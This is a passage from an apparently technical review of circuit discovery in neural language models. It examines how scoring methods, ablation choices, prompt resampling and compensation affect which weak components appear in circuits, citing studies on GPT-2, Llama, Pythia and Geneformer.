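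Scoring every component can also reveal strong ones that a selective analysis would miss. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, gives an example from outside language modelling, using Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov divided one layer's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. Earlier work had traced the effects of 30 features chosen because they matched known biology. The new analysis traced all 4,065 active features and found 1,393,850 effects on later features above its cut-off, compared with 52,116 before.

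The number of connections per feature varied widely, with a median of 284 and a maximum of 2,138. Eight of the 20 best-connected features matched no known biological function, so the earlier selection rule would have excluded them. The 72 features with more than a thousand connections each were 1.8% of all features. From these figures, they can have had only between 5% and 11% of the connections, so most of the connections belonged to features with fewer.

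### Cancellation across token positions

A component can also score low because researchers added up its effects too early. Most automated searches give each edge one score for the whole text, although the edge may do different things at different words.

Suppose one edge scores 1.0 at the repeated name in an IOI sentence and −0.9 at the final word. These scores nearly cancel when summed, so the edge looks weak, with a total of 0.1. Another edge that scores only 0.05 at each of ten positions totals 0.5 and ranks higher.

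Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small, using attribution patching. To measure cancellation, they ranked edges by the sum of their signed scores across positions, then again with the signs removed before summing. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, or about 55 of the top 330, given roughly 33,000 edges in the model. Rankings made by the same method from different samples of prompts disagreed on only 3.9%, so sampling error can't account for most of the change.

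To measure inflation, the researchers ranked edges by the sum of their absolute scores across positions, then by their largest absolute score at any one position. Switching between the two measures changed 17.5% of the edges in the top 1%, compared with 3.6% between samples. The difference was smaller further down the ranking but still about 12% in the top 10%. How positions were combined therefore mattered most among the strongest edges, where most cut-offs for small circuits lie.

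Haklay and colleagues propose scoring an edge separately at each position. When texts differ in length, they first divide the words into spans with the same role, such as the subject of the sentence, so that they can average over comparable places. On Greater-Than, circuits that specified positions needed far fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Some of that saving must come from dropping edges at words where they do nothing.

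Rios-Sialer and colleagues averaged each component's gradient scores in Qwen over all token positions after the system prompt. In a long prompt, a head that acts strongly at one word would lose most of its score, and a head with opposite effects at two words could lose almost all of it. They later found, on other prompts, that the important activity was concentrated near the end of the text, so dilution plausibly explains at least some of the low scores in Qwen's long tail.

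### The case for short lists

The best evidence against a long tail comes from individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. Around 100 neurons were enough to control the choice between singular and plural verbs. A circuit of about 200 nearly matched the full model's performance by itself, and removing it eliminated nearly all of the model's performance.

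Two choices made the circuits this small. The first was to score neurons before the MLP mixes their activations into its output. Suppose one neuron produced the whole effect by writing a vector with 4,096 non-zero entries. It would be one strong component if neurons were scored, but 4,096 weaker ones if each entry of the MLP's output were scored. In the experiments, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. At least some long tails therefore come from dividing the model into the wrong components.

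The scoring method also affected circuit size. Arora and colleagues found that integrated gradients gave larger circuits than RelP, a method that treats the model's non-linear steps as linear when it estimates a neuron's influence. RelP's circuits were smaller because it was better at ranking the important neurons near the top, not because fewer neurons mattered.

These results are strong for agreement, but the 200 neurons are only part of the computation. Attention heads were not among the candidates, and the test ablated only MLP neurons, so the 200 neurons relied on whatever attention supplied. The connections were also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting with the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness, so a computation that involves few neurons can still be hard to draw as a diagram.

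Arora and colleagues asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method kept 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total they were explaining. The researchers then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer, which shows that those five groups influence it, but the other 234 neurons may still matter. The researchers say that reasonably comprehensive circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

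*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how typical such short lists are. The study looked for small groups of neurons in the same model without choosing a task first. It used ten million prompts to find neurons that repeatedly ranked among the most influential together, then tested the groups on new prompts. A group counted if it had at most 128 neurons, removing it changed the prediction, and keeping it preserved the prediction when all but a few of the other MLP neurons in the same layers were removed.

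Such groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. They explained at least 12 layers on 3.3% of prompts. The method examined only the last token and could easily miss groups, so the true share may be higher. Many of the successes involved common phrases, formatting and grammar. The researchers speculate that models reserve small groups of neurons for frequent operations that need precise answers. Subject–verb agreement is one such operation, so the 200-neuron circuit may describe that task well but not be typical of ordinary text. The wide range of densities in *Sparse or Dense?* also suggests that a model has no single tail length.

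### What separate scores cannot show

Even a complete distribution of scores describes components one at a time, so it can't distinguish components that contribute independently from those that partly substitute for one another. Removing partial substitutes together does more damage than the sum of their scores. But the sum can overestimate the damage if several components affect the same later step and removing a few of them is enough to disrupt it.

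Shilov and colleagues found a clear example of substitution among six neurons that make Llama choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". They kept these six, removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers and measured the KL divergence from the intact model. The divergence was 0.06 with all six present and stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 when any one was removed, so each looked negligible. Removing the most important pair raised it to 0.65, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. One of the six could produce most of the effect alone, but the others could make up for its removal. In a group of neurons that copies words from earlier in the text, however, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

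Adding up the separate scores would have missed almost the entire effect of the six neurons in Llama, but in Geneformer it would have exaggerated the combined effect of related features. Kendiukhov removed sets of Geneformer features related to the same biological process and compared the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects. Pairs had about 74% of that sum, and sets of three had about 59%.

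## Whether the same weak members return in repeated runs

Repeating a search on fresh prompts should usually recover the weak members of a circuit that have a real effect and drop those that passed the cut-off by luck. But a member near the cut-off can appear in some runs and not others even when its effect is real. Suppose a search keeps every edge that scores above 0.05, and the choice of prompts gives each score a standard error of 0.01. An edge with a true average of 0.04 is four standard errors above zero, but it passes the cut-off in about 16% of runs. An edge with a true average of exactly 0.05 passes in half of runs, and using more prompts doesn't change that.

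Researchers usually measure the agreement between two runs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of members the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Readers can't tell from a middling value which members the runs disagree on. In the additive example with its 125,970 equally good circuits, slight noise would determine which twelve of the twenty weak components a run selects, and two runs would share about seven of the twelve on average. The three strong components would return every time, but the Jaccard index would be about 0.5.

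### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit searches on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. They used EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients form of edge attribution patching. For the bootstrap experiment, they made 100 datasets by sampling prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They ran the whole search on each dataset. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

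| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model gave different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases (no agreement task) | 0.799 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is more stable under changes of wording than individual edges are under sampling noise. On IOI in the base Llama model, however, circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but on only 15% with new datasets. Resampling a dataset should not change the circuit more than replacing it does, so the two experiments probably also differed in other ways.

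Most of these circuits are also tiny. The agreement circuit in GPT-2 small is a single edge, so its overlap of 1.00 means only that the strongest edge stayed the strongest. With the default settings, the IOI circuit had 20 edges and a bootstrap overlap of 0.67 in GPT-2 small, and seven edges and an overlap of 0.34 in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Even the top-ranked edges are therefore unstable, and these figures are little evidence about a tail of hundreds of edges.

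Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects for every edge on IOI in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average. Using 100 prompts makes this manageable, since the standard error is then only 5% of the average. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. They also point out that their overlap measure counts all edges equally, so a circuit with a stable core could look unstable if its peripheral edges changed.

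Wu and colleagues used larger samples and analysed each sentence template separately. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four sets of 1,000, searched for a circuit on each set and compared all six pairs of circuits. They did this in four models and at many circuit sizes. Their scoring method, CEAP, generally produced circuits that overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, with similar faithfulness. Some of the disagreement between runs must therefore come from how EAP-IG estimates effects.

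EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average slope, whereas CEAP multiplies each small change by the slope at that point and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, while the slope is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. The true effect is 1, and CEAP gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, but EAP-IG gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. EAP-IG would therefore rank the edge carrying this activation below an edge with a steady effect of 0.6.

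### Heavier tails on some prompts

Wu and colleagues also measured how heavy the tail of the scores is. They related it to variation between prompts, not to the overlap between runs. For each prompt, they sorted the edges by the size of their scores and divided each score by the total, which gives shares u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Their measure, which they call normalized momentum, is

μ = 1 × u₁ + 2 × u₂ + 3 × u₃ + …

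μ is higher when more of the total comes from edges far down the ranking. Four edges with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give μ = 1.6, while four equal shares give 2.5.

Among circuits of the same size, those for prompts with a high μ captured a smaller share of the total score and were less faithful. The tail was heaviest on prompts where switching from the corrupted to the clean input changed the model's output little. Wu and colleagues explain this by "selective contribution scaling", meaning that when the model responds more strongly to a prompt, the strong edges contribute much more and the weak ones only a little more. If three strong edges contribute 1.0 each on one prompt and 0.2 each on another, while twenty weak edges contribute 0.05 each on both, the strong edges supply 75% of the effect on the first prompt and 37.5% on the second. A circuit without the weak edges therefore looks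 adequate on the first prompt and poor on the second.

Adding lower-ranked edges sometimes increased the error. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an error of 0.267, where zero is perfect, but the error rose to about 80 in some larger circuits.

### Reuse from one prompt to the next

Li and Subramani looked for a separate circuit for each prompt and asked how often the same members reappeared. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used 1,000 prompts per task and five models with roughly 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

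They ranked a model's components by attribution score on each prompt and kept the top K%. They formed a consensus circuit from the components that appeared in at least P% of the 1,000 prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 20 components and 17 are in the consensus circuit, reuse for that prompt is 85%.

P is a second cut-off on how often a component is selected, not on how large its effect is. At P = 50%, a component that dominates 40% of the prompts fails, while one that barely makes the top 10% on 60% of them passes.

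The table gives the results at K = 10% and P = 50%. RelP is the method Arora and colleagues used to find their small circuits of neurons. The last column compares the damage to a task from removing its own consensus circuit with the average damage from removing another task's circuit.

| Unit | Method | Median reuse | Extra accuracy lost when the circuit is the task's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
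| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

For heads and MLPs under EAP-IG, mean reuse falls to 60.8% at P = 85% and 38.5% at P = 100%. More than a third of a typical prompt's circuit therefore consists of components that appear in the circuits for all 1,000 prompts, and the rest are missing from at least one.

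Neuron reuse of 3.9% is low but well above chance. If each prompt selected 10% of the neurons at random, every neuron would appear in about 10% of the circuits and none would come near 50%. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so 3.9% amounts to roughly 900 to 1,400 recurring neurons in each prompt's circuit. On every task except IOI and the logical expressions, removing the consensus neurons also did far more harm than removing the same number of other neurons at random. Very few of the recurring neurons appear on nearly every prompt, since reuse is practically zero by P = 85%.

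High reuse doesn't guarantee importance either. On logical expressions, the same heads and MLPs recurred from prompt to prompt, but removing them did little more harm than removing random components of the same types. Li and Subramani also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined afterwards, although the model's accuracy stayed around chance for most of training. Evidently, components can recur consistently in a model that can't yet do the task.

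### The same members for every task

Under EAP-IG, removing another task's heads and MLPs hurt a task almost exactly as much as removing its own. The circuits of different tasks overlapped heavily, with an average Jaccard index of 0.56, and many were mostly MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLPs were about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. In the two Gemma models, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits.

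In Gemma 2 2B, high reuse is almost unavoidable when most of the top 10% of components are MLPs. The model has 234 components, including 26 MLPs, so the top 10% is 23 components. If two circuits of that size contain only MLPs, they share at least 20 members, whatever the tasks are. The cut-off then mostly separates MLPs from heads, because the effect of a whole MLP combines the contributions of thousands of neurons.

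In Llama-3.2-3B, the 17 components that appeared in the EAP-IG consensus circuits of all six tasks were 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One head attended 7.9 times as much to the beginning-of-text marker as to the prompt itself, a common pattern in heads that have nothing specific to attend to. The other two attended to the relevant words in every task. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence that the shared components are general-purpose, but they did not analyse what the 14 MLPs do.

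Components that the model uses for many tasks can still take part in a particular one. If the model can't add without its early MLPs, an account of how it adds may have to include them. The comparison between tasks is also insensitive when removal does severe damage. If removing either of two circuits brings accuracy close to zero, the two accuracies will barely differ, even if one circuit also contains a few task-specific heads.

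Li and Subramani addressed part of this problem by splitting pairs of circuits into shared and exclusive components, using only members that appeared on all 1,000 prompts. Removing the components exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks, which is good evidence that they have a specific role. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Although these components appeared on every prompt, Li and Subramani suspect that they are either noise from the scoring method or relevant parts that can't support the task alone. If they are noise, the scoring error must be consistent, because random errors would not have selected the same components 1,000 times.

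### Two methods, two circuits

A consistent error of this kind would show up as disagreement between methods, and Li and Subramani found a lot of it. The choice of method affected membership more than the choice of task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. If each circuit had 20 components, the first pair would share seven or eight of them and the second pair about 14.

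The methods may disagree partly because they measure different things. Unlike the EAP-IG scores, Li and Subramani's RelP scores come from the corrupted prompt alone and estimate the effect of restoring a component. Chen and colleagues found that searches that corrupt return different edges from searches that restore when either of two paths is enough on its own. A low overlap therefore doesn't show that either method is wrong.

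Smaller changes of method can also alter a circuit's size and members. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues changed the replacement values and took the median score across prompts instead of the sum. One setting gave a circuit with 28 edges and the other gave one with 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, but their answers differed from the model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. For IOI in the base model, circuits ranged from 5 to 448 edges across settings within the same family of methods.

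Circuits found by different methods don't always perform equally well. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of the same size in a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a Jaccard index of 0.28. The ACDC circuits copied a word correctly 88% of the time and the EAP-IG circuits 2%. EAP-IG needed five times as many edges to reach 60%. An edge may score low because the method ranked it badly, and running the same method again would repeat the error.

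### Rare words and common words

The main experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied how common the words in the prompts were and kept the task the same. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture. The researchers drew three independent sets of prompts for each of the five conditions and ran ACDC with each set on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

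| Parameters | Jaccard index, same band, new prompts | Jaccard index, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Changing the frequency band reduced the overlap only slightly in every model. Most of the disagreement also appeared when the researchers repeated the search in the same band. In the four largest models, the circuits for rarer words were also somewhat larger. In the largest model, circuits contained 3.2% of the edges at the low end of the frequency range and 2.5% at the high end.

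The unstable edges were mostly borderline. Of the edges that appeared in only one of the five conditions, 87–93% appeared in just one of the three repeats. Of those that appeared in all five conditions, 57–82% appeared in all three repeats. This contrast is partly due to the classification, since an edge that ACDC rarely selects is unlikely to appear in all five conditions. But when the researchers ranked the edges separately by EAP-IG, 59–84% of the one-condition edges, depending on the model, fell outside a circuit of the same size, while the edges common to all conditions ranked well inside it.

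Despite these differences, the circuits performed similarly. A circuit's accuracy on another set of prompts from the same band was 99.0–101.7% of its accuracy on its own set. Circuits also worked on other bands, though circuits for common words did worse on rare words than circuits for rare words did on common ones, probably because the common-word circuits were smaller. In the largest model, the edges shared by all five conditions reached only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy, but edges shared by at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in all models above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to return every time is therefore too strict. An edge missing from one or two conditions may still be useful, or another edge may have taken its place.

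The researchers then added to the common core the edges they classed as specific to one band. Accuracy on the other bands rose 81–97% as much as accuracy on that band. The reported gains match the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges apparently included some that several bands shared. The result is still evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

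They also replaced the model's internal state at the last word with its state on a prompt from another band. In the models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The replacement worked best in the late layers, where the state may already contain the answer, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model found it.

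To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt: copy a word from the prompt, or recall an answer memorised in training. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules, and adding edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, although two deliberately separated rules are easier to tell apart than subtle variations of one mechanism.

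### Different forms of the same task

Changing a prompt's structure seems to change the circuit more than changing its words does. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all across groups. Noise in single-prompt scores can't explain this difference, because it would have reduced the overlap within the groups too. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, since people can express the task in countless ways.

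Low overlap alone does not show that the computation differs, as the word-frequency experiment demonstrates. Wu and colleagues report one more direct sign of a difference. They tried to use a circuit from one sentence to make plural verbs more likely in another, but it made singular verbs more likely.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this more systematically in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, for example IOI with three people instead of two, or with letters instead of names. They compared 136 pairs of versions in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each pair, they checked whether a circuit found on one version was as faithful on the other as that version's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise. The circuits transferred both ways in 43 pairs, only one way in 86, and not at all in 7.

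The largest failures involved prompts that list objects and boxes and then ask what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, circuits transferred both ways in all nine comparisons. That task closely resembles the copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, so the two studies agree where their tasks are similar.

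The cut-off may explain some of the failures. Each circuit contained the top 5% of edges, so an edge that both versions use would be missing from one circuit if it ranked just outside the top 5% on that version. A gradual change in edge strengths could then look like a change of mechanism. Overlap was again a poor predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

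Rai and colleagues also showed that a single faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box-task circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A search on an equal mixture of the two tasks returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Only 28% of its edges belonged to both separate circuits, and nearly all the others belonged to one of them.

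Averaging over such a mixture can make a strong edge look weak. An edge that contributes 1.0 on a tenth of the prompts and nothing on the rest has an average score of 0.1. In any large sample with the same mixture, its score will again be close to 0.1, even though it never contributes 0.1 on any single prompt. Rai and colleagues therefore suggest grouping prompts by their attribution scores before looking for circuits. In the seven pairs that did not transfer at all, this grouping largely separated the two versions. For the other pairs, the circuits from these groups were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

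### What a repeatable score can establish

When a weak edge passes the cut-off in nearly every run on fresh prompts, luck in the choice of prompts can't plausibly explain why it is in the circuit. Its score is then reliable for that method, kind of ablation and range of prompts. Reporting how often each edge returned would preserve more of this information than reporting a single circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, combining the repeats by majority vote also raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

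Showing what role a component plays in a task takes more evidence than a reliable score. The 14 MLPs that Llama-3.2-3B shares across six tasks have reliable scores on all six, but nobody has worked out what they contribute to any of them. Removing a component can show that a task depends on it, and comparing the damage across tasks can show whether the dependence is specific to that task, but neither result explains what the component does.

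A member that does not return may still have a role. If two edges can replace each other and each run keeps only one of them, each may return in about half the runs. An edge whose score lies exactly on the cut-off may return just as often, so the return rate alone is not enough to distinguish a substitute from a borderline edge.

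## Whether weak components matter when tested as a group

To find out what weak components contribute together, researchers can remove a set of them and see whether the behaviour fails, or keep only that set and see whether it survives. But removing almost any large set does some damage, and keeping a large enough set usually preserves the behaviour, so researchers need something to compare the result with.

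Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared six circuits with random alternatives. Four were the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits and an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences in a small two-layer model. The other two came from models that the compiler Tracr built from written programs, so the researchers knew the correct circuits.

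### Tests against chance

For the equivalence test, Shi and colleagues counted the prompts on which a circuit did the task better than the full model. A circuit that contains the whole mechanism should do better about half the time, and they accepted anything between 40% and 60%. The IOI circuit did better on 24% of prompts, Docstring on 10%, Greater-Than on 7% and induction on 3%. The test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit can fail badly by omitting only weak components. If the missing components would add just 0.05 to the logit difference on every prompt, the circuit will do worse than the full model every time.

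The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores on each prompt are related to the full model's. If nothing relevant to the task remains, the scores should be unrelated. Only the induction circuit and the two compiled circuits passed. For the other three, the scores were more closely related than chance would explain, which suggests that some of the mechanism lies outside the circuit. The relation could also arise because some prompts are harder for any part of the model. Passing is only limited evidence that nothing relevant remains, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real dependence.

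Shi and colleagues tested minimality by removing one edge at a time from the circuit and measuring the change in score. To judge whether a change was large enough, they added a random path to the circuit, assumed it was irrelevant, and removed one of its edges, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times per circuit. They counted an edge as unnecessary if its effect clearly failed to exceed those of 90% of the random edges, and a circuit failed if it had even one unnecessary edge. IOI and Greater-Than failed. They list Docstring as passing in their main results, but in an appendix they say it fails and that fewer than half of its edges stand out from the random ones.

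Shi and colleagues suggest this comparison as a principled way to choose ACDC's threshold. It gives the cut-off a reference point only if the random paths are irrelevant. In a model where weak contributions are widespread, many random paths would have small effects, and the test would reject circuit members with effects of the same size. The test also removes edges one at a time, so it can't detect edges that can substitute for each other.

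The researchers then removed edges cumulatively, starting with the least necessary. Removing about half of the Greater-Than edges and about 20% of the IOI edges had little effect on faithfulness. In IOI, faithfulness rose and fell as edges were removed, which they link to heads that work against the right answer. Some of the removable edges were probably never part of the original explanations, because Conmy and colleagues had built the IOI edge list by connecting whole classes of heads. Still, this is direct evidence that many weak edges are unnecessary even as a group, at least for faithfulness.

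The sufficiency test compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits of a chosen size. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits, though small, did significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But a random 90% of the edges would on average miss 26 of the 262 in the Greater-Than circuit, and if the edges were drawn independently, the chance of missing none would be about one in a trillion. The result shows that losing a few important edges does more harm than losing everything outside the circuit. It provides little evidence about the circuit's weaker edges, since a circuit made up of the strong edges and a hundred useless ones could also pass.

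Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, applied the same test to automated circuits made only of attention heads. Their circuits were more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when the random circuits contained up to about 60% of the model's heads on IOI and Greater-Than, and up to about 80% on Docstring. The Greater-Than circuit contained eight of the model's 144 heads (5.5%). Circuits found by hand still did better than automated ones of the same size.

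To test partial necessity, Shi and colleagues compared the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random set of edges of the same size. Removing each of the four circuits discovered in trained models did more damage than removing random edges from outside that circuit. This was no longer true for the Docstring circuit when the random edges were drawn from the whole model.

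| Test | Compiled circuits | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Conflicting reports |
| Sufficiency: size of the random circuits beaten | – | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Partial necessity, random edges from outside the circuit | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
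| Partial necessity, random edges from the whole model | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

For IOI and Greater-Than, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit, which casts doubt on the necessity scores. This happened when Shi and colleagues substituted activations from a corrupted prompt, but not when they used zeros. Replacing every activation makes the model process the corrupted prompt, so it may end up with no preference between the two names. If only the circuit is replaced, parts that oppose the right answer keep working, and the logit difference can fall below zero, which is further from the intact model's. They conclude that the damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

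### How compensation distorts single scores

Removing components in groups matters most when the rest of the model compensates for the loss of one. McGrath and colleagues measured this compensation in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared an attention layer's direct effect, which is how strongly its output favours the model's preferred next token, with its total effect, which is how much that token's logit changes when the layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation also removes input to later layers. When middle layers were ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

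Substitution explained only part of this. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. In others, late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's logit lowered it by less. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and an MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the MLP subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The ablation then makes a strong head look weak, even though no other component has replaced its contribution.

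Some compensation comes from LayerNorm rather than from other components. Before a model converts the residual stream into logits, LayerNorm divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges whatever is left. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head enlarges the rest by 2%. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5, or 14.79, so the head's score, which is the drop in the logit, is 0.21. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

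They argue that circuit searches can still work despite partial repair, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. Near the cut-off, however, repair can decide whether a component is included in the circuit. With a threshold of 0.05, a head with a direct effect of 0.10 is excluded if the model makes up for 70% of that effect, because its score falls to 0.03, while a head with a direct effect of 0.06 is included if the model makes up for only 10%, because its score is 0.054.

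A component may look irrelevant when tested alone because another is already performing the same function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this on the eight Backup Name Movers in IOI. When the researchers ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, little better than chance. When they ranked heads by how much those effects grew after the three Name Movers were removed, this rose to 94%. Part of the improvement is expected, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the same three heads. Still, the comparison shows that a head's score when ablated alone can be a poor predictor of its effect after other heads are removed.

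A head that contributes more after a deletion may not have been dormant beforehand. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that deletion gives a single measurement, which cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. If a backup's contribution rises from 0 to 0.4 when the Name Movers are deleted, it may have risen by 0.1 for each quarter of their output lost, or stayed at 0 until almost all their output was gone. Researchers could tell the difference by reducing the Name Movers' output in steps.

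In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream during ordinary text processing. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Some apparent self-repair in these families may therefore be a normal correction that shrinks when there is less to correct. This can't explain the IOI backups, because the pattern was absent in GPT-2.

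The components that compensate can also differ from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a small Pythia model and looked at the tokens where compensation was strongest. For each token, they listed the ten neurons that compensated most. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. Adding a fixed set of backups to the circuit would miss most of this compensation.

### Choosing the least harmful replacement

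Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance, because the replacement value may itself disrupt the model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information the model needs, from spoofing. Spoofing occurs when the replacement carries misleading information, such as a name from another prompt, or conflicts with the model's other activations in a way that never happened in training.

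Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's prompts.

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output with the component set to a, and L measures the difference. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean. Because a* is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any particular prompt. No other replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can change the output less on average. This includes random replacements, because their average effect is the average over the values they are drawn from, and none of those values changes the output less than a* does.

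On IOI in GPT-2 small, the median component's optimal-ablation score was 33% of its mean-ablation score, 18% of its resample-ablation score and 11% of its zero-ablation score. Most of a typical component's score under those three methods therefore came from spoofing. A threshold of 0.02 would keep a component that scores 0.03 under mean ablation but drop it under optimal ablation, where it would score about 0.01. The resampled values here came from unrelated IOI prompts. When they came from the same sentence with different names, which is closer to what many circuit searches use, the optimal-ablation score was 89% of the resample-ablation score.

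Optimal ablation can also make effects look more concentrated. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson obscured the subject of a factual sentence and then restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last word. With random noise obscuring the subject, the best group recovered about 20% of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7%. With an optimal constant, the figures were 43% and 1.7%. The noise apparently produced some of the weak contributions in the first test.

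Circuits also need fewer edges to match the model when ablating the parts outside them disrupts the model less. With 1,000 edges on IOI, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best under matched prompts, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. A better search method also reduced circuit size. Using matched prompts, Li and Janson's method found a 385-edge circuit, less than half the size of the smallest ACDC circuit of comparable quality.

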